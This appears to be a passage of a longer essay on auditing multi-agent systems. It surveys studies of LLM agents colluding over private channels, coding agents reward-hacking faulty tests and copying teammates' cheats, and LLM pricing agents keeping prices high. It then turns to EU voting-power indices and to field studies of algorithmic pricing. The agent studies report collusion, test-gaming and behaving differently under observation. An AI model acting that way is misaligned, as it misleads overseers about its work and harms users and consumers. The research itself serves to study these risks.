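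Colluders sometimes interfered with each other. In one set of experiments on the ticket task, they tried to influence the rest of the team by presenting self-serving suggestions as helpful, claiming authority or offering favours. At least one of these tactics reduced the colluders' regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and communication network. But in the worst cases, claiming authority multiplied their regret by 2.65 and offering favours multiplied it by 2.77, because both colluders went for the same ticket. These are averages of only five runs each, so chance may have exaggerated them.

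An auditor would have needed to read these pairs' messages to notice an attempt that might succeed with a more capable model, and to check their actions to avoid overestimating what the pairs could achieve.

One comparison, in the hospital task, did involve a change in powers. Some coalitions included the agent that distributes supplies, while others consisted only of departments. Nakamura and colleagues told the colluders to benefit themselves without visibly harming the overall result. Coalitions with the supply agent had an average regret of at most 0.08, compared with 0.2 to 0.32 for those without it, although a power audit would have picked out the supply agent as the one to watch.

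Information can also protect a team without changing what agents are allowed to do. When a monitor read the private channel and reported suspicious plans to everyone, the average advantage of GPT-5.4 mini agents instructed to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42.

### Cheating that spreads between coding agents

Unlike collusion, cheating on one's own work doesn't require a partner. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once per round it played.

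Each agent gets a programming problem with a faulty test, which every correct solution fails. The instructions forbid writing code just to pass the test and tell the agent to report a problem it cannot solve as specified. An honest agent therefore submits correct code that fails, or reports the fault. A cheating agent writes code that detects the test and returns the wrong answer needed to pass it.

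In team conditions, agents can also read a file of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled to show whether the system accepted each one. Each agent works in its own copy of the problem and alone determines whether its submission cheats. The file's contents do not change the agent's powers.

In teams of 4 and 16 agents, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because some problems could have been easier to cheat on for everyone. Another experiment avoids this difficulty by placing a set number of accepted cheats in the file:

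| Accepted cheats in the file | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| one | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Even without an example to copy, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated often. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases with this sentence, while agents with an empty file cheated in 4 of 68 without it.

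The results differ greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, including the one that produced the 94% figure. Vaid mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

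An accepted cheat could influence an agent by showing that cheating is permitted, by showing how to do it, or both. The labels suggest that permission matters, since the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68% when the file added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But in a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. These agents may have learned a method from the examples. An agent may be able to cheat but not know how until it sees an example, like the robber who is able to open the safe but does not know the code.

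Neither explanation resembles the database example, where the agents voted unanimously for deletion and no single vote could change the result. In Vaid's experiments, each agent's choice determines its own result, whatever the others do. An equilibrium analysis would predict the spread of cheating only if it included what the agents learn from one another.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of the agents cheated in any round, so the task mattered at least as much as the network.

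### When honest teammates cannot stop it

An honest member's objection also did not reliably protect the shared work of Vaid's teams, and its effect depended on where and when it appeared. If the file did not label the cheat as accepted, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 to 18 of 84. A note in the file next to an honest agent's code had almost no effect, since 78 of 84 agents cheated with it and 81 without it. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the chat warning, compared with 20% when the same warning followed an unlabelled cheat.

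Vaid connects this with an observation by Paglieri and colleagues, whose agents reported a cheat to their group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. Vaid suggests letting honest agents reverse an acceptance. Unlike a warning, this would change the agents' powers, and an auditor could see the change in the effectivity function. The operator would then have to consider that a dishonest agent might use the same power to reject good work.

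### Prices under differently worded instructions

Language models that set prices can be compared more directly with game theory, because researchers can calculate the equilibrium. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products for 300 rounds. In each round, both agents set a price, then saw both prices and their own sales and profit. They could not exchange messages. Each product cost 1 to make. The equilibrium price in a single round would be 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would charge 1.92.

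The experimenters compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority. In one, they also told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to explore bold options and noted that a seller that undercuts its competitor usually sells more. They ran each version 21 times, with the same possible prices in both.

Under the second version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the equilibrium and the monopoly price. Under the first version, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The hint about lower prices gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with either set of instructions whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, all said yes.

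The instructions seem to have worked partly by changing the plans that agents wrote for the next round. Agents given the first version mentioned avoiding a price war more often. Fish and colleagues then went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised the next price by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting the competitor lowered it by about the same amount.

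In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79, which confirms that a much newer model also keeps prices high. They used only the first version of the instructions, so the effect of the wording remains untested on that model.

Changing the model while keeping the instructions the same can matter more. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) put four sellers in a similar market, with a one-round equilibrium price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The profit measure below is 0% at the equilibrium and 100% at the monopoly level.

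| Model running all four sellers | Average price | Profit measure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |

GPT-5 nano's negative figure does not mean that its sellers competed harder. They usually charged so much that customers stopped buying.

In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all sellers opened at a price of 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of the equilibrium profit. The agents described this situation as stable and said nobody had a reason to leave it. But under Lee's demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have raised its profit for that round from 0.03 to 0.49. Agents can therefore remain at an outcome that is bad for all of them even when it is not an equilibrium of the single round. An auditor who calculated only equilibria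 would have missed this outcome.

The mixture of models also affects the outcome. When each of Lee's four models ran one seller, the profit measure was only 2%. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, another pricing study from 2026, likewise reports that language models paired with a simpler learning algorithm stayed near competitive prices. An operator who tests several copies of one model may therefore learn little about how a mixed group will behave.

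In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) varied what agents saw and how often they updated their pricing. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full history, including the competitor's prices, kept prices high. Agents that updated their pricing less often and saw only a summary of their own results moved towards the competitive price. When the researchers changed one feature at a time, hiding the competitor's prices and summarising the history had the largest effects, although results varied widely across the five runs of each version.

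A power audit would detect the effect of hiding competitors' prices only if it listed what the agents can force over the whole sequence of rounds. In any one round, a seller can choose from the same prices whether or not it sees its competitor's. But over several rounds, a seller that can't see those prices can't follow a rule such as "match the competitor's last price", just as the second person in Gibbard's example cannot force a match without seeing the other's shirt. Even an audit of the whole sequence would not detect a change in the wording of the instructions.

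### Populations that settle on a name

The pricing agents had a reason to prefer some outcomes to others, but the agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) did not. In the main setup, 24 agents meet in random pairs, and each picks one of ten letters. Both gain points if they pick the same letter and lose points otherwise. An agent remembers only its last five meetings and does not know that it belongs to a larger group.

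The whole group nevertheless settles on one letter. Three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds, and the oldest, Llama 2 70B, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Every letter gives the agents the same reward, and swapping two letters would not change the agents' powers or incentives. So even an auditor who knew the full rules and the agents' goals could not predict which letter would win. Yet some letters won much more often than others. With only two letters available, agents showed no clear preference in their first meeting, but the group still favoured one letter. The bias came from how the agents responded to their memories. In one example with the letters M and Q, an agent whose first two attempts had both failed chose M 85% of the time after trying M and then Q, but chose Q only 45% of the time after trying Q and then M.

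Testing one agent on its first choice would not have revealed this bias. An auditor would have had to test the agent with different histories or watch a group of agents.

Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter from the one the group had settled on. When there were enough of these agents, everyone else switched to their letter. Such a minority cannot force the switch, because the others could keep using the old letter. The force test from the discussion of worst-case audits would therefore not flag the minority, even though it can bring about the switch in practice. A larger minority is needed to replace a letter that the group tends to favour.

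### Comparing the effects

The table below lists the main comparisons and shows where a change mattered. It does not rank the studies, because their effects have different units.

| Study | What agents could do | What changed | Did powers change? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | choose tasks and exchange messages | private channel for two agents | no | collusion rating up 0.51 out of 5; no reliable gain from actions |
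| Nakamura and colleagues | schedule patients and move supplies | supply agent joins the colluders | yes | colluders' regret at most 0.08 instead of 0.2 to 0.32 |
| Vaid | submit code or report a fault | one accepted cheat in a shared file | no | cheating up 41 to 77 percentage points in three models; none by Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Fish and colleagues | set a price | wording of the instructions | no | profits close to the monopoly level instead of about halfway |
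| Lee | set a price | model running the sellers | no | profit measure from −15% to 79% |
| Ashery and colleagues | choose a letter | which of two equivalent letters the group starts with | no | a larger minority needed to replace the favoured letter |

Vaid's file had a much clearer effect on actions than the private channel did. One likely reason is that an agent can copy a cheat by itself, while two colluders have to find a plan that benefits them and both carry it out. Vaid's task also made cheating especially tempting, because no honest solution could pass the tests. Agents on an ordinary software project, where correct code usually passes, would have less reason to copy a cheat.

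The other tasks are artificial in different ways. Agents in COLOSSEUM decide after one period of discussion, so they cannot build trust or punish a partner later. The pricing markets have a fixed number of sellers, so new competitors cannot enter. The letters in the naming experiment have no meaning outside it, while a real convention might affect safety or cost and give some agents a reason to resist it.

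Even details of the experimental material can change the result. Vaid's agents copied cheats written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An auditor who tested agents with invented examples of bad behaviour might therefore underestimate how readily they copy it from one another.

Many of the models are also old. Fish and colleagues' comparison of instructions used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the naming experiment used models from 2023 and 2024. Lee tested more recent models, but chose the cheapest from each company and kept their reasoning to a minimum. Vaid's experiments include much newer models, and the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna was larger than any trend with age would suggest. An operator cannot assume that a newer model will be safer, or that a result for one company's model applies to another's.

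Finally, agents may behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. Nakamura and colleagues used interactive simulations partly to make this less likely, but did not measure whether it happened. An agent that suspects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or might treat it as a game in which nobody gets hurt. Comparing conditions can still be informative if the agent is equally suspicious in all of them. But an unexplained private channel could itself make an agent suspicious, and the comparison would then mix the effect of the channel with the effect of recognising the test. Giving two agents an extra channel that everyone can read would be a useful control. It would also help separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk, which Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully do with their experiment.

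## Voting power and budget outcomes in the European Union

The European Union has decades of records on real decisions, unlike the experiments with AI agents. Member governments vote under published rules in the Council of Ministers, and the accounts show how much of the budget each country received. Political scientists and economists have long used these records to debate whether a measure of power that ignores preferences can predict outcomes.

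### How power indices work

A *power index* gives each voter a number that depends only on the voting rule. Suppose three members vote yes or no on a proposal. Member A has two votes, B and C have one each, and the proposal needs three votes to pass. The *winning coalitions*, the groups with enough votes to pass it, are AB, AC and ABC.

The two best-known indices both measure how often a member is decisive, meaning that the proposal passes with its support and fails without it. They rest on different assumptions about the other members:

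- The *Penrose-Banzhaf index* treats every combination of the others' votes as equally likely. B and C can vote in four ways, and A is decisive in the three where at least one of them votes yes. B is decisive only if A votes yes and C votes no, and C only if A votes yes and B votes no. The values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4.
- The *Shapley-Shubik index* supposes that members join the yes side one at a time, with every order equally likely. The decisive member is the one whose arrival completes a winning coalition. This is A in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

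In general, each index adds up a weight for every winning coalition that would lose without the member in question. With n members in total and s in the coalition, the weights are:

Penrose-Banzhaf: 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

Shapley-Shubik: (s − 1)! (n − s)! / n!

Rescaling the Penrose-Banzhaf values to add up to 1 gives A 60% of the power, compared with 67% on the Shapley-Shubik index. Both indices use the same winning coalitions, so the difference comes entirely from their assumptions about voting behaviour.

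A list of winning coalitions is a special case of an effectivity function, with "pass" and "fail" as the only outcomes. A coalition can force a pass if it is winning, and can force a failure if the members outside it do not form a winning coalition. Member A can therefore block a proposal alone but needs a partner to pass one. An index reduces these facts to one number per member, so it cannot distinguish two rules that have the same effectivity function. For example, both indices give the three database agents equal scores under the voting rule and the kingmaker rule, even though agent 1 has a special role in each.

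The list of winning coalitions can be informative without any index. Leech (2003), in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach*, mentions Luxembourg's powerless vote in the original Council and examines a group of eight countries that share a seat on the board of the International Monetary Fund. If the group decides by simple majority, any two of Spain, Mexico and Venezuela can win, and the five Central American members never make a difference. The three large countries thus have the same powers as the database agents, although Spain has about 18% more votes than Mexico.

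For the original Council of six countries, the figures are:

| Country | Share of votes | Penrose-Banzhaf, rescaled | Shapley-Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.3% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 11.8% | 14.3% | 15.0% |
| Luxembourg | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

### The case against using them for the EU

In 1999, the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* published a debate on whether power indices are useful for studying the EU. In *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) argued that they are not. They objected that the indices either ignore participants' preferences or include them in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They also objected that the indices leave out the strategic effects of the EU's procedures, above all who sets the agenda. They considered these faults "congenital"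 and called for models based on non-cooperative game theory, which derive outcomes from each participant's strategies and preferences.

A small example shows how much the right to propose can matter. Three members with one vote each decide by majority how much to put into a new fund, which gets nothing if they fail to agree. They would like to spend 2, 4 and 10 billion euros, and each prefers amounts closer to its own figure. Each member has a third of the power on either index. The result depends on the procedure:

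- If anyone can propose amendments, they settle on 4 billion, because a majority prefers this to any other amount.
- If only the member who wants 2 billion can make a proposal, and the others must take it or leave it, the result is 2 billion, which all three prefer to nothing.
- If only the member who wants 10 billion can make such a proposal, the result is 8 billion. This is the most that the middle member will accept, since it is no further from 4 than zero is.

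Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz (2015), in *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, describe how the European Commission drafts the EU budget, which the Council and the European Parliament then amend and adopt over two readings. The role of each institution has changed several times. If the right to propose or amend moves from one institution to another but the Council's votes stay the same, so do the countries' power indices within the Council. The experiments with laboratory committees showed that such changes can affect what people choose.

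### The defence: designing fair rules

Manfred Holler and Mika Widgrén, and separately Jan-Erik Lane and Sven Berg, defended the indices in the same issue. According to Garrett and Tsebelis's *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* (1999), both pairs agreed that the indices cannot take account of the EU's institutional structure, but held that they are better suited to designing institutions under uncertainty. Both appealed to the philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, the idea that people should choose fair rules without knowing who will benefit from them.

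Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, took up this defence. A constitution should not depend on what the present members want, because governments and alliances change. Preferences also differ from issue to issue. Britain and Spain, for example, might be at opposite extremes on fishing but close together on something else.

Leech illustrates the problem with considering alliances when allocating votes. Designers might give France fewer votes because it tends to side with Germany, and Britain more because it tends to act alone. Such an allocation would seem arbitrary and would offer no guidance on how many votes a new member should get.

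A power index can guide the design of voting rules. If designers want every EU citizen to have the same chance of indirectly casting the decisive vote in the Council, each country's Penrose-Banzhaf index should be proportional to the square root of its population. Sweden proposed voting weights based on these square roots during the 2000 negotiations.

Garrett and Tsebelis replied that ignorance of the future does not justify treating all possible states as equally likely, because the result then depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. The count of worrying cases in the database example had the same problem. Leech later argued that the Penrose-Banzhaf index does not need probabilities, since one can count the situations in which a member's right to vote makes a difference. That works for comparing rights, but estimating how often a member will actually be decisive still requires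 knowing how likely each situation is.

Felsenthal and Machover also accused both sides of mixing up two kinds of power. One is influence over whether a proposal passes, which the Penrose-Banzhaf index measures. The other is a member's expected share of a prize that the winners divide among themselves, which the Shapley-Shubik index is meant to capture.

The confusion affected one of Garrett and Tsebelis's arguments. They pointed out that if four Mediterranean governments voted as a bloc, their combined share of power on the rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf index would fall from about 0.32, the sum of their separate shares, to 0.247, and asked why they would ever form one. Felsenthal and Machover answered that this would be a good objection if the index measured shares of a prize, but it measures influence relative to everyone else's. The bloc's absolute chance of being decisive would be 0.355, higher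 than the sum of the four governments' separate chances, 0.325. A bloc can gain influence while its relative share falls, because other members may gain influence too.

On procedures, Felsenthal and Machover replied that one can combine the voting rules of several institutions into a single larger voting game. This answers the claim that an index can only describe the Council in isolation, but the problem of the three-member fund remains, because even a combined list of winning coalitions does not show who chooses the proposal.

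The defence is convincing for constitutional design, but the objection about prediction largely stands. Some of the pioneers accepted this limit from the start. Leech quotes the sociologist James Coleman, who wrote in 1971 that counting all divisions of the voters equally is appropriate for analysing formal power but does not provide "a basis for behavioural prediction" when more is known about the members.

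### Averaging over preferences

Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt tried to reconcile the two camps in the same 1999 debate. To calculate their *strategic power index*, they model the full procedure and find the equilibrium for many possible sets of preferences. A member counts as more powerful the closer the outcome is, on average, to what it wants.

Napel and Widgrén (2002), in *Strategic Power Revisited*, objected that the strategic power index measures success, which a member can enjoy without any power. In one of their examples, three voters choose between −1, 0 (the status quo) and 1. Voter 1 always wants 0, while each of the others is equally likely to want any of the three. The status quo loses only when voters 2 and 3 both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two of nine cases. The index ranks voter 1 first because the outcome is closest on average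 to what voter 1 wants, yet the outcomes would be the same if voter 1 had no vote. Luxembourg was a real case, because it often agreed with Belgium and the Netherlands.

Napel and Widgrén proposed to measure power in two steps. For given preferences and a given procedure, they compare the actual outcome with a *shadow outcome*, the one that would have resulted if the member had acted differently or wanted something different. They then average this impact over all the situations that might arise:

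μᵢ = ∫ Dᵢ(ξ) dP(ξ)

Here ξ is a possible situation, Dᵢ(ξ) is member i's impact in it, and P gives the probability of each situation. If every member votes yes or no at random with equal probability, the result is the Penrose-Banzhaf index. A different assumption about the votes gives the Shapley-Shubik index.

In the three-member fund with free amendments, the outcome is always the middle member's figure. If that member wants slightly more, the outcome rises by the same amount, so the middle member has an impact of 1 and the other two have an impact of 0. If all three draw their preferences independently from the same distribution, each is in the middle a third of the time, so each has an average impact of 1/3. If one country usually holds moderate views and another usually holds extreme ones, the moderate country's average is higher. Anyone who uses the average therefore has to decide how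 much to assume about preferences.

A member's measured power also depends on the choice of shadow outcome. Suppose the member who wants 10 billion is the agenda setter and makes the only proposal, so the outcome is 8 billion. It would still propose 8 billion if it wanted slightly more or less, so its impact is 0 when measured by changes in its preferences. An analyst who used this measure would wrongly conclude that the agenda setter had no power. Its impact is large when measured by changes in its actions, because it could have proposed any smaller amount. Napel and Widgrén list several such measures and leave open which is the most relevant.

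In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Braham and Holler (2005) rejected preference-based indices altogether. They defined power as a generic ability to affect outcomes and argued that it is a property only of a game form, not of a game with preferences. On this view, a member has an ability whether or not it wants to use it, just as salt is soluble even while it is dry. This position put Holler at odds with Widgrén, with whom he had defended power indices in 1999.

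In *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, a reply to Braham and Holler, Napel and Widgrén (2005) argued that a player's preferences affect how others respond, and therefore what the player can choose between. For instance, what Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what other governments thought he wanted to do with it. Napel and Widgrén also questioned whether abilities can be separated from preferences at all. Braham and Holler would remove an option from the game form if a phobia made a person unable to want it, but keep it if the person merely disliked it. Napel and Widgrén pointed out that strong dislike shades into phobia.

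In the database example, under the kingmaker rule with the rankings acb, cab and bac, agent 1 does not pick agent 3 because it expects agent 3 to leave the faulty database alone. If agent 3 liked a repair best, agent 1 would pick it and agent 3 would decide the outcome. Agent 3's preferences therefore determine whether it gets to decide, but they don't affect what it can force, because the definition of what an agent can force already allows for every possible response by the others. Braham and Holler are thus right about the ability to force an outcome, and Napel and Widgrén are right that predicting who will shape the outcome takes more information. The dispute continued when Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011) defended their own index again in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*.

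### Testing voting power on the budget

The EU budget allows a more direct test. *Budget Allocation in an Expanding EU* (Widgrén, 2006) compares it to dividing a cake, because most of the money goes back to member countries and one country's gain is another's loss. Member states agree unanimously, and well in advance, on the rules for contributions, but the Council decides on spending every year by qualified majority. If governments simply use their votes to get money, each country's share of spending should reflect its voting power. The Shapley-Shubik index is the natural choice for this test because it is meant to measure shares of a prize.

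The rival explanation, the *needs view*, is that the EU divides the money according to its declared aims of supporting farmers and poorer regions. In 2005, 43% of spending went to agriculture and 36% to regional and social programmes. Widgrén doubts that need explains how the money is divided. He cites the economist Richard Baldwin's finding that the largest 1.5% of farms received 27% of the farm money, while the smallest 52% received 4%.

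*What determines EU decision making?* (Kauppi and Widgrén, 2004) compares the two explanations using data from 1976 to 2001. It uses regression to estimate how a country's budget share varies with each factor while the others stay the same. The factors include the country's Shapley-Shubik index, its share of the EU's agricultural production and its income per head relative to the rest of the EU.

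Among member states with the same level of need, those with one more percentage point of voting power received 0.55 to 0.65 percentage points more of the budget. Adjusting for Britain's rebate and similar payments raised this figure to between 0.78 and 0.86. Kauppi and Widgrén concluded that power politics accounted for at least 60% of spending and the budget's declared aims for the rest.

This is a strong result for a measure that contains no information about what governments wanted. It is still a correlation, and governments negotiate over votes as well as money. In the final minutes of the Nice summit in 2000, for example, Spain raised its allocation from 26 votes to 27. A government that bargains well might obtain both more votes and more money, even if the votes had no effect on the money.

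Kauppi and Widgrén then used power measures that allow some countries to have similar preferences or to cooperate, and found that power politics could explain as much as 90% of the budget shares. This higher figure is not preference-free, because it depends on which countries tend to agree.

To find such patterns, they split the 15 members into two groups in all 32,768 possible ways. For each split, they assumed that members of one group supported a random proposal with some probability t and members of the other with probability 1 − t. They then calculated each country's power and tested how well it explained the budget. France and Germany were in the same group in 95 of the 100 best-fitting splits.

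This agrees with the formally established cooperation between France and Germany. But choosing the best of so many candidates will improve the fit even if some of the pattern is accidental. The 95 splits are also not independent confirmations, since many may differ only in where they place a few small countries. A fairer test would identify the alliances from other evidence, such as records of negotiations, and check whether they explain the budget outcomes.

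Widgrén also reports a simpler regression, from his work with Kauppi, that leaves out need. It uses each country's average budget share between one enlargement and the next, giving 46 observations. If voting power alone determined the shares, each percentage point of power would bring one percentage point of the budget. The estimate was 1.12, or 1.00 after adjusting for Franco-German cooperation. Both figures are close to this prediction, but large countries tend to have large farm sectors as well as many votes, so some of the estimated effect of voting power may reflect money that countries received for their farms.

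### A failed forecast and later explanations

A model that fits past budgets well can still predict new ones badly. Ten countries joined the EU in May 2004, most of them small and therefore with many votes for their size. In *Voting rules and budget allocation in the enlarged EU*, Kauppi and Widgrén (2007) expected enlargement to greatly affect what the existing members received. Widgrén's own forecast was that it would cost those members a net 20.1 billion euros a year under the new voting rules, and 22.8 billion under the old weights.

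The actual cost in 2005 was 4.0 billion. The model correctly predicted for most countries whether they would gain or lose overall, but it was wrong about Spain, which was still a net recipient, and Sweden, which was a net contributor.

Widgrén gave several reasons for the error. The year studied was the new members' first full year in the EU. The existing members had agreed on a spending plan for 2000 to 2006 before the new members could vote, and had capped what any country could receive at 4% of its national income. The sums promised to the new members were also rising. He maintained that the model describes the long run, in which everything it leaves out, including agenda-setting and how strongly governments feel about an issue, should even out.

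These reasons are plausible, but they support Garrett and Tsebelis on the main point. The old members had already settled much of what the new members would be voting on, which the index doesn't measure. Also, a failed forecast can always be called premature unless the model specifies how long the long run is.

Kauppi and Widgrén later made this kind of advance agreement part of their explanation. *The Excess Power Puzzle of the EU Budget* (Kauppi and Widgrén, 2009) supports the idea that members use one-off bargains in the budget battle to restrict later allocations. France and Spain gained most from these restrictions, while Austria, Finland, Sweden and the new members lost most.

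Britain's rebate shows how such a bargain can work. In the mid-1980s, the EU was running out of money and needed every member's consent to raise more, so Britain could refuse until the others agreed to reduce its payments. Two decades later, the reduction was still worth about 0.3% of British national income a year. If bargains like this last, the effects of procedure and timing do not average out over many decisions, contrary to the earlier model's assumption.

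The 2004 model also covered only the Council. *Do Benevolent Aspects Have Room in Explaining EU Budget Receipts?* (Kauppi and Widgrén, 2009) adds the European Parliament. Kauppi and Widgrén assume that the Parliament uses its say over regional spending to support the declared aims, while governments in the Council pursue their own interests.

Zaporozhets and colleagues repeated the original test with data up to 2012, using statistical methods designed for shares, which must lie between 0% and 100%. They also compared the Shapley-Shubik index with another preference-free measure, the *nucleolus*, which divides a prize so that whenever one member objects to another's share, the other has a valid reply. In the example with members A, B and C, the nucleolus gives A the entire prize, because A needs only one partner and can play B and C off against each other. The Shapley-Shubik index gives A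 two thirds.

The table shows how many percentage points of the budget went with an extra percentage point of power, at the same level of need.

| Budget share | Measure of power | Ordinary regression | Method designed for shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Shapley-Shubik | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Total | nucleolus | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Adjusted for rebates | Shapley-Shubik | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Adjusted for rebates | nucleolus | 0.32 | 0.24 |

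With the original index and ordinary regression, the longer period gives almost the same estimate as before. The better method lowers the estimate by about a quarter, and the nucleolus lowers it by more than half. Part of the drop with the nucleolus occurs because it varies more between countries, so a difference of one percentage point is smaller relative to the typical difference. Even after adjusting for this, the effect is only about half as large. A country one standard deviation (a typical distance) above the average in power received about 2 extra percentage points of the total budget according to the Shapley-Shubik index, and about 1 according to the nucleolus.

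Zaporozhets and colleagues still found that voting power matters, but less than Kauppi and Widgrén had thought, and that farming and low income matter more. The effect of power also changed as the EU grew, so an estimate from one period may not hold in the next.

The budget data do little to settle which measure is right. The Shapley-Shubik index fits slightly better in the simplest regressions, but the gap nearly disappears once the analysis allows for enlargement, and the nucleolus does better in one of the more advanced models. Zaporozhets and colleagues prefer the nucleolus mainly on theoretical grounds, partly because it can equal what members expect to receive under a procedure much like the offer procedure in the laboratory. They thus had to refer to how the bargaining works to justify a measure that leaves out procedures.

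## Evidence from pricing software and AI agents in use

German petrol stations could charge whatever they liked both before and after many of them bought pricing software, so their price records show how outcomes can change when the rules stay the same. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these records in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the first field study of widespread pricing software. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, so the researchers could follow prices nationwide.

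### Working out who used the software

No public record shows which stations adopted the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two members of the team, describe the four signs they used:

- how many times a day the station changed its price;
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes;
- how strongly it responded to changes in the price of crude oil;
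- how strongly it responded to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Brand headquarters often help their stations pay for new technology, and their decisions should have little to do with any one station's circumstances.

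The outcome they measured was the margin, which is the retail price minus the wholesale price. It rose after adoption, but only at stations with a competitor nearby. A 2021 draft by Assad and colleagues used three signs of adoption instead of four, and some of its estimates differ from the later ones:

| | 2021 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
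| Average rise in margin after adoption | about 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where all local stations adopted, compared with markets where none did | about 38% (two stations) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
| Rise where only some local stations adopted | none | none |

The averages evidently depend on how one identifies adopters. But both versions show a large rise when all the local competitors adopt and no rise otherwise, which is the pattern that matters most here.

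### Was it the software?

A brand might have changed its whole pricing policy when it introduced the software, and the method would then attribute the policy's effect to the software. Better demand forecasts could also raise margins without weakening competition. Under either explanation, margins should also have risen at stations without local competitors, but the draft found no significant change there. It also found that the highest prices at these stations fell.

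The timing also supports the view that the software raised margins. In markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted it. Software that learns from experience might well need a year, whereas if the rise was due to whatever led the stations to adopt, that factor would have to affect margins a year late. The delay also means there is little data from after the rise began, because most stations adopted in mid-2017 and the draft's data end in December 2018.

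Once both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The speed of the response partly reflects the method, since fast reactions were one of the signs used to identify adoption. The method does not explain the difference between cuts and increases, which fits the idea that the software made undercutting unprofitable.

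The data do not show whether competing stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If two programs learned separately to avoid price cuts, an auditor would list two agents with the same powers as before. If one company's program set both prices, that company could raise both without anyone else's help. According to the developers, most customers let the software run without human intervention, so the auditor would have to list the software company as an agent with considerable power.

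### Rents set by shared software

In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected data on which American apartment managers used pricing software between 2005 and 2019. Two products, YieldStar and Lease Rent Options (LRO), dominated the market until late 2017.

The software made rents respond faster to the economy. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings that used it charged less than comparable buildings and had fewer empty apartments. During the recovery, they charged more and had more empty apartments. The pattern during the recovery could also come from coordination, so Calder-Wang and Kim modelled renters' demand in ten cities and compared two explanations of the rents, one in which each manager maximises its own profit and one in which all users of the same software maximise their joint profit.

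The joint-profit model fitted better for YieldStar users and for LRO users. There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. For 2019, the difference between the models averages $25 a month per apartment.

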